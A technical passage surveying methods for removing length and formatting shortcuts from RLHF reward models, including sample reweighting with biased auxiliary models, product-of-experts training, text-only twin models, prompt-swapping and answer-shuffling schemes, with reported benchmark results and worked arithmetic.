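It helps to write down what the reward model ends up learning. Let m* be the margin that ordinary training would reach with unlimited data, and let m_s be the shortcut-reliant model's own margin. Dividing by p divides the odds behind m* by the odds behind m_s, so training on the weighted pairs settles at

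$$m = m^{*} - m_s$$

The subtraction removes whatever the auxiliary model has learned. If that model has learned only length, this removes the effect of length, along with any real quality that length happened to signal. If it has learned everything that can be learned from the data, m_s equals m* and the new reward model gives every answer the same score.

### Making a model biased on purpose

Nobody has the ideal auxiliary model, so researchers have approximated it, at first with image classifiers. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) starts with an experiment on coloured handwritten digits, in which the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. Nam and colleagues trained one network to name the colour and another to name the digit, then tested both on images where colour and digit were unrelated. The colour network scored 99.97%, while the digit network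 scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a digit network trained on unbiased images. The correlation was the same for both networks, so they concluded that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

They also found that the harm happens early in training. The loss on images that followed the shortcut quickly fell to almost nothing. The loss on the counterexamples rose at first and fell only after the model had nearly learned the other images.

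Later theory explains this pattern in simple networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that, when the network learns the shortcut first, there is a period from the start of training in which the expected loss is below log 2 on every example that follows the shortcut and above log 2 on every counterexample. Log 2, or about 0.69, is the loss of a model that cannot tell the two labels apart. During this period, the loss alone is enough to separate the counterexamples from the examples that follow the shortcut.

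Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result for a two-layer network in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Early in training, the shortcut's influence on the output grows in proportion to its squared strength multiplied by how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. Somewhat later, on examples that follow the shortcut, the real feature contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-strength ratios of the shortcut and the real feature. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the real feature's, that contribution is at most about 0.14, with labels of +1 and −1.

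Both proofs concern idealised networks that start from random weights. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model that already represents much about quality, so the order of learning is less certain. Still, the confident mistakes in Singhal and colleagues' training logs were mostly on pairs where the chosen answer was shorter, which fits the theory.

*Learning from Failure* strengthens this early bias with a different loss. Where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

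$$\frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}$$

and its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q at 0.7, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual pull, while one at 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network goes on learning what it already believes and largely gives up on the rest. A second network trains alongside it on the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

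$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D}$$

Here L_B is the biased network's loss on the example and L_D is the second network's. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this weighting raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses the colour labels and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, reached 59.7%.

A year later, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) dropped the special loss. The method trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, collects the training examples that it gets wrong, and trains a fresh model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. Stopping early makes the first model biased. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, for two image tasks and two text tasks. The last column gives the share of the collected mistakes that came from the group where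 ordinary training does worst.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses labels) | Mistakes from the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 7.8% |

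Most of the flagged examples are not from the worst-performing group. But that group makes up only about 1% of each dataset, so even a 2.2% share of the flagged examples roughly doubles its presence. On Waterbirds, replacing every flagged example with another from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the benefit comes from the mix of groups rather than the particular examples.

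The method needs shortcut labels for tuning instead of training. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of copies by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. *Learning from Failure* fell even further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 images were enough, although halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy by about ten points. A short program can label such a set for length and formatting, but this kind of tuning isn't possible for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

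Yang and colleagues try to avoid this tuning with SPARE, which groups the examples in each class by the network's output early in training, then samples each group in inverse proportion to its size. Groups of 80 and 20 would get weights in the ratio 1 to 4, the same as the ideal weights above. They also warn that when an older method finds only a few of the counterexamples, it has to weight them very heavily, which amplifies any milder shortcut within that small set.

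### A length-biased expert

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, brought this line of work to reward models and to length. They train two models together as a product of experts, an older technique in which models multiply their predictions. For a preference pair, multiplying two probabilities and rescaling them comes to the same thing as adding two margins, so the loss in its usual form is

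$$-\log \sigma(m_{\text{main}} + m_{\text{bias}})$$

This method has no explicit weights, but its effect is much the same. Suppose the biased expert already gives the longer answer a margin of 1.39, which matches an 80% win rate, and the main expert still scores all answers equally. The slope of the loss is 0.2 on each of the 80 pairs where the longer answer wins and 0.8 on each of the 20 where it loses. Each group's total is 16, and the two pull in opposite directions, so adding a length bonus to the main expert would not reduce the loss. With unlimited data, the main expert's margin settles at m* − m_bias, the same margin the ideal weights would have produced. The developers discard the biased expert after training.

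To keep the biased expert simple, Shen and colleagues give it 560 million parameters, compared with the main expert's 7 billion, and a higher learning rate. They reason that small models trained with large steps pick up coarser patterns. They also add random noise to the numerical representation of each word fragment, which blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact.

In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for reward models built on BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. The effect on policies was clearer. Reinforcement learning from the Alpaca model lengthened answers by 34% with the ordinary reward and by 14% with the debiased one. Human annotators gave the debiased policy a score of 57.5% against the ordinary one, counting ties as half, though they judged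 only a limited number of samples.

### A twin that cannot see the picture

A more reliable way to keep a model from learning something is to withhold the input it would need. *The Devil Is in the Details* does this for reward models that score answers to questions about images. Its shortcut-reliant model starts from the same weights as the main reward model and trains on the same pairs, but with the images removed.

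Without the images, the twin did suspiciously well, picking the chosen answer in 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% of test pairs on three preference datasets, compared with 87.1%, 100% and 87.0% for the model that had them. In POVID, the dataset with the near-perfect scores, a program made the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. The inserted text tends to contain unrequested description, which a model can detect without the image.

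These cues do not carry over to other data. When the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other two, average accuracy dropped from 91.4% to 68.1%. In these tests, the ordinary model was 39.5 points less accurate on pairs the twin got wrong than on pairs the twin got right. So the ordinary model had mostly learned to judge the text, even though it had access to the image. Cutting the largest dataset from 79,000 questions to 3,000 hardly changed the transfer accuracy of the model trained on it, so the amount of data did not cause the drop.

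*The Devil Is in the Details* trains the two models side by side and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

L is the main model's loss on the pair, and L_t is the text-only twin's. The weight w is the one from *Learning from Failure*, with the twin replacing the biased network. Training treats w as a fixed number at each step, so the main model cannot lower its loss by changing the weight.

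If the main model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 on each of two pairs, its loss on each is 0.51. If the twin gives 0.95 on the first pair, L_t is 0.05 and the weight is 0.05/0.56, or about 0.09. If the twin gives 0.2 on the second, L_t is 1.61 and the weight is 1.61/2.12, or about 0.76. The second pair, which the twin gets wrong, therefore counts about eight times as much as the first. The ideal weights for these probabilities would be 1.05 and 5, so the second pair would count a little under five times as much.

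The two kinds of weight also produce different final models. A main model that can use only length, trained on the 80 and 20 pairs beside a twin that gives them 0.8 and 0.2, ends up with no length bonus under the ideal weights. Under the relative weights, its bonus grows until it matches the twin's. The two models then have equal losses on every pair, so every weight is one half and the two groups of pairs balance as they do in ordinary training. Relative weights therefore slow the learning of the shortcut but don't prevent it, and they help only if the main model learns something better in the meantime.

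If the auxiliary model exaggerates the shortcut, the main model can overcorrect. With the loss from *Learning from Failure* and q at 0.7, a biased network that sees only length would give the longer answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8. By the same calculation, the main model would then strongly prefer the shorter answer. Real models have more than length to learn from, so both cases are extremes, but they may help explain why these methods are so sensitive to tuning.

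On real data, the weights raised average accuracy over the six transfer tests from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the three tests that matched the training data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss is expected on matching data because the text cues do predict the label there. Those results come from an 8-billion-parameter model. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the transfer tests.

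The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each question, with GPT-4o as the judge. MM-Vet tests a broad range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests whether answers stay faithful to the image.

| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback data, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
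| VLFeedback data, weighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID data, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID data, weighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V data, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V data, weighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The weighted model did better in all nine comparisons, sometimes by very little. In three of them, selection with the ordinary reward model was worse than no selection, and the weighted model corrected this each time. The judge is a weakness because GPT-4 models have their own stylistic preferences. The scores also do not measure whether the selected answers became shorter or plainer.

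### What this says about length and formatting

These results concern text-only shortcuts in general, and length seems to be a small part of them. When the researchers discarded test pairs until the chosen answer was longer no more often than the rejected one, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. The researchers did not measure formatting separately. *The Devil Is in the Details* suggests replacing the twin with a different handicapped model for each kind of shortcut, but does not try this.

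There is less direct evidence on length. Shen and colleagues ran the closest test, but they report only a modest drop in correlation for two of their three reward models. Zhao and colleagues fitted a purer length detector, a length-only network with about 6,400 parameters, but they used it to penalise correlation, not to weight pairs, and someone has to identify length as the shortcut first. Wang and colleagues tried a weighting based on length alone, and it did badly. It overcorrected so far that the reward model scored higher on RM-Bench's Hard split than on its Easy split, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell considerably.

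No comparable test for formatting seems to have been published. One could train a twin model that sees only an answer's layout, with every word replaced by a placeholder, but this again requires specifying the shortcut.

### When the auxiliary model has learned quality

The main model learns m* − m_s, so the reward loses any real quality that the auxiliary model's predictions capture. This is a serious worry for Shen and colleagues' biased expert. Picking the longer answer is right on about 58% of the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so length could explain the biased expert's score of 56.4% at 560 million parameters, but length alone could not explain its 66.7% at 7.1 billion. At every model size compared, the main expert was at most 0.9 points ahead of the biased expert.

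| Accuracy by model size | 560M | 1.7B | 3B | 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased expert | 56.4% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 66.7% |
| Main expert | 57.1% | 59.8% | 63.2% | 67.5% |

Accuracy doesn't show what the biased expert learned, because the extra points of accuracy could come from other shortcuts. A policy trained on the biased expert alone gave answers about as long as the ordinary policy's, but a separate reward model based on GPT-J gave them an average score of 0.148, compared with 0.241 for the ordinary policy and 0.191 for the starting policy. By that measure, the biased expert rewards length most. The safest reading is that a small, noisy expert is mostly a length detector, and that making it larger turns it into a second reward model.

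Early stopping has the same weakness, because some kinds of quality are easy to learn. A reward model probably learns within a few steps that gibberish loses to a sensible answer, and an auxiliary model stopped at that point would reduce the weight of those pairs. Withholding an input reduces this problem, since the text-only twin cannot learn to check an answer against the picture. However, it still receives the question and both answers, so it can learn to recognise a clear or relevant answer. Nor can this method be applied directly to a reward model for text, which has no picture to withhold.

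### When the label is wrong

An auxiliary model has a high loss both on pairs that contradict the shortcut and on pairs the annotator mislabelled, so the loss alone cannot separate useful counterexamples from errors. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that the loss function used in *Learning from Failure* was first designed to make networks ignore mislabelled examples. A model trained with it fits the easy, clean examples and is slow to memorise the hard, noisy ones. Debiasing methods train the auxiliary model with the same loss but then give the most weight to the examples it fits poorly.

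Even a moderate error rate becomes a large one among the counterexamples. Suppose annotators mark the wrong answer in a random 10% of pairs, and choose the longer answer in 80 pairs out of 100. Without the errors, they would have chosen it in 87.5. About 9 of the 20 apparent counterexamples are therefore mislabelled, compared with about 1 of the other 80 pairs. Giving the counterexamples their ideal weight of 5 and the other pairs theirs of 1.25 raises the mislabelled pairs' share of the total weight from 10% to 23%.

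The harm from *Just Train Twice*'s low precision depends on which extra examples it flags. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) argues that flagging too many does little damage, because a correctly labelled ordinary example is mostly harmless even with extra weight. That seems right, but extra weight on a mislabelled pair trains the reward model more strongly to prefer the worse response.

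Lin and colleagues' coloured digits may be a case of this. In their version, a quarter of the labels contradict the digit's shape by design, and *Learning from Failure* (LfF) did badly, though it had done well on Nam and colleagues' digits, where the labels were correct. The two tests also differ in other ways, so noise may not fully explain the results. Preference data is closer to the noisy case. A person could reread the flagged pairs and remove the errors, which would be less work than labelling the whole dataset but would bring back some of the labour that these methods are meant to save.

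### When the auxiliary model has memorised its counterexamples

A large network trained for long enough can fit every training pair, including those that contradict its shortcut, which leaves no errors to use for setting the weights. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports image classifiers that often scored 100% on the training examples from minority groups but still did poorly on new examples from those groups. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with less or more training.

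Reward models behave in the same way. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare the probability the model gave to the chosen answer with and without training on that pair. A large gap means that the model had memorised the pair.

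The reward models tended to get a pair right without having seen it when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but often had to memorise the pair when the chosen answer was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the pairs with the largest gaps tended to have brief chosen answers, some only one word long. The models also readily favoured compliant answers and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. The patterns in Community were less clear.

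The reward models had only a billion parameters, though a smaller-scale rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The individual estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. Verhoeven and colleagues also stress that they measured associations and did not intervene on the models to establish causes.

The weights depend on the auxiliary model's errors on counterexamples, and memorisation removes those errors. Suppose an auxiliary model gives the chosen answer in a counterexample pair a probability of 0.2 before training on that pair and 0.9 afterwards. The ideal weight drops from 5 to 1.1. If the main model's probability stays at 0.6, the relative weight drops from 0.76 to 0.17. The pair now looks like one that the shortcut explains, although the auxiliary model would still get a new pair of the same kind wrong.

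The obvious remedy is to score each pair with a model that was not trained on it. *The Devil Is in the Details* comes close to this, perhaps unintentionally, because it trains for a single epoch, so the twin sets each pair's weight the first time it processes that pair. The protection is imperfect in a dataset such as VLFeedback, which has four answers to every question, because the same answer can appear in several pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues' held-out probabilities are the right quantity in principle, but they require 25 training runs, which is a lot of computation for a set of weights.

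Splitting the data takes fewer resources. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains a network on one part of the data and then retrains only its final layer on another. Its reported results compare well with those of *Just Train Twice*. The same idea would apply to preference pairs, with an auxiliary model trained on each half of the data and used to score the other half.

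*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* looks for counterexamples by measuring how the fully trained model's predictions change when the input is perturbed. Retraining with the flagged examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have. The result comes from a single training run on one image dataset, and the study did not compare the method with competing methods under matched conditions.

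## Can scoring an answer without its question expose the shortcut?

Developers can test a text reward model for shortcuts by having it score answers without the question. Length, lists, bold type and a confident tone are all visible in the answer alone, but relevance depends on the question, and correctness usually does too. If a reward model strongly prefers one answer to another regardless of the question, it is probably responding to surface features. Like the text-only twin used for questions about images, this test doesn't require anyone to identify the feature first.

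Ordinary training does little to make a reward model use the question. Each pair of answers usually appears in the data with just one question, so a model can lower its Bradley-Terry loss by learning which kinds of answer are preferred. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, checked for this in a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They replaced the questions in two of its training datasets with random ones from the same data and recomputed the reward margins between the paired answers. The new margins still centred on the original values, so the question had contributed little to them.

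### Splitting the margin in two

Mao and colleagues treat each reward as the sum of a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related reward, which depends on the prompt and answer together. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so they split the margin of each pair instead of the individual scores.

Averaging each answer's score over many prompts can give a misleading estimate of the prompt-free part, because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. Suppose answer B beats answer A by one point on 99.9% of prompts, but A scores a million on the rest. The averages then favour A by about 1,000 to 1. Scores for different prompts also don't have to share a scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss and every comparison within that prompt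 unchanged.

Mao and colleagues therefore average preferences. They require that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the preference the model shows when its prompt is averaged out, and that the prompt-free preference carry no information that comes from the prompt. A useless split also meets these conditions, because a preference that never varies carries no information at all. To exclude it, they choose the split that makes the prompt-related preference as variable as possible. They prove that the solution is the number m_free satisfying

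$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma(m(x') - m_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here m(x′) is the pair's margin when the answers follow prompt x′. After subtracting m_free, the model favours each answer equally on average over prompts. The margin that remains under the pair's own prompt is the prompt-related part. The left side falls steadily as m_free rises, so a binary search can find m_free. This method needs no second model, but the reward model has to score both answers under every sampled prompt.

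In principle, the average weights each prompt by how likely it was to produce these two answers. Developers can calculate that likelihood if a language model wrote the answers and its parameters are available. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly drawn prompts.

The table shows three invented pairs with p = 1/2. To keep the arithmetic simple, all other prompts give the same margin, so m_free is the midpoint of the two margins.

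| What drives the margin | Own prompt | Other prompts | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly length | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Only the fit to the question | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fit to the question, against length | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The second row shows a weakness of the fixed share. The two answers tie under every other prompt, yet half of the margin counts as prompt-free, and all of it would if p were 1. Mao and colleagues call this estimate pessimistic, since nothing in the data proves that the preference depends on the prompt. Under a fixed share, pairs with large margins also tend to get large prompt-free margins, whatever the cause.

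### Training first on the pairs with small prompt-free margins

The method uses m_free to decide which pairs to train on at each step. A clustering algorithm divides recent pairs into those with small and large prompt-free margins, and a moving average of the boundary serves as the threshold. Pairs below the threshold go into the next update, while those above it return to the dataset and can be reconsidered a limited number of times. In the table, the third pair would come first and the first pair last. Counterexample pairs tend to have negative prompt-free margins, so the method trains on them earlier without anyone having labelled them.

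Mao and colleagues tested this on two altered versions of SHP, a preference dataset, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In one version, the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free margin rose quickly on those pairs and fell on the rest, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. With the new ordering, prompt-free margins stayed near zero on both kinds of pair while prompt-related margins grew. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

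The other version added a length instruction to the prompt. For half of the original pairs, the team added a copy with the labels swapped and a request for the shortest possible response if the originally chosen answer was the longer one, or the longest possible response otherwise. A model that ignores the prompt therefore gets contradictory labels from each pair and its copy. With ordinary training, the model scored 46.4% on RewardBench, down from 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. The new ordering raised the score to 51.6%.

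This result is only partly reassuring, because RewardBench measures whether the model kept its general judgement, not how well it learned to follow requests about length. Mao and colleagues explain that their method favoured the original pairs, which were harder to learn, over the copies. But the copies contain a real preference, since someone who asks for a short answer should get one.

### Answers borrowed from other questions

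Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (robust reward model), start from the same assumption but change the data. In their causal diagram, two things can affect which answer people prefer. One is a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both answers and measures how well each answer meets the request. The other is an artefact, which depends only on the answers and covers length, formatting and stock phrases. They aim to remove the arrow from the artefact to the preference. Liu and colleagues show that preference pairs alone cannot always reveal whether this arrow exists, as in the example of the two worlds with the same data.

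They therefore shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets the answers of two other, randomly chosen prompts. A prompt then has its own two answers and four borrowed ones, which make 14 new pairs:

| New pair | Number per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Own chosen answer and a borrowed answer | 4 | Own answer wins |
| Own rejected answer and a borrowed answer | 4 | Own answer wins |
| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

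The rejected answer beats answers borrowed from other questions because it at least addresses the question. Singhal and colleagues used a simpler form of the same idea in their artificial pairs.

Suppose someone asks how many days February has in a leap year, and the chosen answer is "Twenty-nine." Another prompt is about pruning roses, and its chosen answer is a 400-word guide with headings and bullet points. Shuffling makes the guide the rejected answer to the February question. If a reward model with a strong length bias gives the guide 1.5 and the short answer 0.5, the margin is −1.0 and the loss is 1.31. The model cannot fix this by preferring short answers in general, because the guide has to score higher than a short borrowed answer when the prompt is about roses.

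This balance is exact before any filtering. Each answer wins four of the new pairs under its own prompt. It also loses four, because it is reused as an irrelevant answer under two other prompts and loses to both of the original answers each time. No feature of the answer alone can therefore predict the winner, and a model that ignores the prompt cannot get its loss on these pairs below 0.69, the loss from guessing. In the ties, any length bonus between two irrelevant answers also raises the loss.

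Liu and colleagues applied this to 700,000 preference pairs. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of them. Their model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reads both answers together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each answer separately. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the team checked a random half and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million new pairs, roughly a third of those checked, and brought the total to 2.4 million.

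Average accuracy across RewardBench's four categories rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 97.8% to 96.5% on the easier chat questions and from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The safety gain fits the assumption, since the same refusal can be right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement on reasoning better than it explains the drop.

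The effect on policies was larger. The next table compares answers chosen by best-of-n selection with answers from policies trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of their own answers ranked by the reward model. The win rates are against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

| Reward model | Use | Average length in characters | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
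| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary | DPO | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | DPO | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| RRM | DPO | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

RRM made answers much shorter without lowering the plain win rate, whereas ODIN lowered it. Best-of-8 selection with RRM also gave answers averaging 1,770 characters, so searching among eight times as many answers did not increase the length. The ties made hardly any difference here, although other methods rely on ties alone.

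Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen answers. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's answers at random. Best-of-n selection picked answers with the phrase less often when it used RRM than when it used an ordinary model trained on the same altered data. They did not run a similar test with lists or bold text, so the case that RRM also works against formatting shortcuts depends on the argument that formatting, too, is visible without the prompt.

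### Why the added pairs need not remove the shortcut

Training on the enlarged dataset can still leave a length bias, so Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they offer a proof that no causal link from artefact to preference remains. The original pairs keep their labels, and the longer answer is preferred in 60% of them. A sufficiently flexible reward model could give all irrelevant answers the same low score and all relevant answers a high score, with a length bonus for the relevant ones only. It would then fit all of the new pairs while keeping its old bias on the original ones. Adding borrowed answers doesn't change the target margin between two answers to the same question, whereas weighting samples with a shortcut-reliant model does.

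RRM's gains must therefore come from how networks learn in practice. A network that has to read the question to rank most of its training pairs probably still uses the question when both answers are relevant. A length bonus that applies only to relevant answers is also harder to learn than one that applies everywhere. The lengths of the policy's responses suggest that this happens to a useful degree, but it may not happen with another model or dataset.

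Mao and colleagues criticise the borrowed pairs for another reason. No person ever judged them, and they argue that training on artificial mismatches interferes with the real preferences. Their own method uses mismatched prompts only to measure the model and trains on human-labelled pairs alone. They compared the two methods on RewardBench, with averages over three runs:

| Starting model and training data | Ordinary | RRM | Small prompt-free margins first |
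|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 300,000 mixed pairs | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, 300,000 mixed pairs | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

RRM thus also outperformed ordinary training when another team tested it with different models. It raised accuracy on reasoning from 78% to 82% in the first row, so the earlier drop may be specific to the original setup. The further gain from ordering the pairs is consistent, but some of it could come from training more on difficult pairs, because large margins tend to produce large prompt-free margins.

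The two methods were closer when Mao and colleagues used the Llama reward models trained on SHP to train policies with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate was 30.5% with the ordinary reward, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with their own method. The difference between the last two is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In best-of-32 selection, their method led RRM by more, 44.7% to 41.1%.

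### Data in which the prompt matters little

Some pairs can be judged correctly without the question. If one answer is coherent and the other is gibberish, almost any prompt gives the same winner. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, find that such data causes trouble of its own, because it encourages the reward model to ignore the prompt, and accuracy suffers. DARM, short for distribution-aware reward modeling, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for staying sensitive to the prompt. In outline, the loss becomes

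$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} - \lambda\, I(X; R \mid Y)$$

where λ sets the strength of the term. I(X; R | Y) is the conditional mutual information between the prompt X and the reward R once the answer Y is known. Take one answer that could follow either of two equally likely prompts. If it gets the same reward after both, the reward reveals nothing about the prompt and the term is zero. If it gets 1.0 after one and −1.0 after the other, the reward identifies the prompt completely and the term reaches its maximum of one bit.

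DARM's reward models were more accurate and consistent than strong baselines, both on data like the training set and on other data, and produced better-aligned policies. The problem that DARM's objective addresses also appears in *Lost in the Context* (2025), which reports that reward models often ignore the parts of the context needed to judge an answer, and improves them by directing more of the network's attention to those parts.

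Making the reward sensitive to the prompt is not enough. A reward model could raise the mutual information between prompt and reward by adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt. This would leave the margin between any two answers to the same prompt unchanged, and so would leave every length bonus unchanged too. A term based on margins instead of single scores would prevent this. But that term would only measure how much the prompt affects the reward, and the model would still have to learn from the preference labels how the prompt should affect it.

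### Correctness can show without the question

An answer often reveals its question, which weakens the assumption that correctness depends on the prompt. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can be checked without knowing the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They had reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct pick the best of several solutions, with the question present, removed or swapped for another. The figures are average accuracy over four test sets.

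| Reward model | One solution, no selection | Question present | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Llama rows are more informative because selection had more room to help. Without seeing the question, the reward models kept about three quarters of the improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check whether a solution is internally consistent and do not really judge it against the problem. But a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a model can spot many errors from the solution alone, and spotting them is a legitimate part of judging quality.

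For debiasing, it matters more whether the question is removed or swapped. If a method scored answers with the question deleted, correct solutions would have a large prompt-free margin, and much of the model's mathematical ability would be misclassified as a shortcut. Swapping the question mostly removes that margin, because both solutions then answer the wrong question. In the Llama rows, selection with a swapped question did no better than taking a single solution. Mao and colleagues' method and RRM both use real but mismatched prompts, so they avoid most of this problem.

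### Clear writing and requests for length

Swapping the prompt doesn't help with qualities that are good in almost any answer, such as clarity, fluency and a sensible order. These qualities give a pair the same large, stable prompt-free margin that a length bonus would, so Mao and colleagues' method postpones both kinds of pair. RRM labels two answers borrowed from other prompts as a tie even if one is clear and the other barely readable. Neither method can distinguish clarity from length, because both features are visible in the answer and both predict the label. The damage is probably limited as long as the original pairs still teach the model to prefer clear writing, but they also teach it to prefer long answers.

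The opposite error arises when the right length depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a detailed guide wants a longer answer than someone who asks for a date, and a good reward model should learn the difference. This preference belongs in the prompt-related part, which these methods leave alone. However, a reward model can learn an exaggerated version of it, such as a large length bonus whenever the prompt contains the word "explain", even when two sentences would do. That bonus largely vanishes when the prompt changes, so the swap test counts much of it as a response to the question. Borrowed answers do not correct it either, because an answer about roses loses to any relevant explanation, long or short.

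## Can small edits to an answer show which training pairs to trust less?

Replacing the question leaves the answer's length and layout unchanged, so a more direct test is to keep the question and edit the answer. If a reward model scores a long answer with headings much higher than the other answer in its pair, and most of that gap disappears after a program removes the headings and repetition, the model was probably relying on those features.

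Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use this test to weight training pairs in *DynaCF*. They edit the chosen answer in each pair, measure how far the edit moves the margin, and lower the pair's weight if the margin moves a lot. Methods that derive weights from a shortcut-reliant model mostly raise the weight of counterexample pairs instead.

### From an edit to a weight

Before training, a program prepares up to four edited versions of each chosen answer, or up to six for code. The prompt and the rejected answer stay the same. During training, the current reward model scores the original pair, which has margin m, and then scores each edited version against the same rejected answer, which gives margins m₁ to m_K. For each edit, DynaCF computes a margin change and a flip indicator:

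$$\Delta_k = |m - m_k|, \qquad F_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_k < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The indicator is 1 when the model scores the edited answer below the rejected one. The sensitivity score s averages both quantities over the K edits, with μ as the penalty for a flip, and the weight w falls as s rises:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_k, \qquad w = \max(w_{\min},\ 1 - \gamma s)$$

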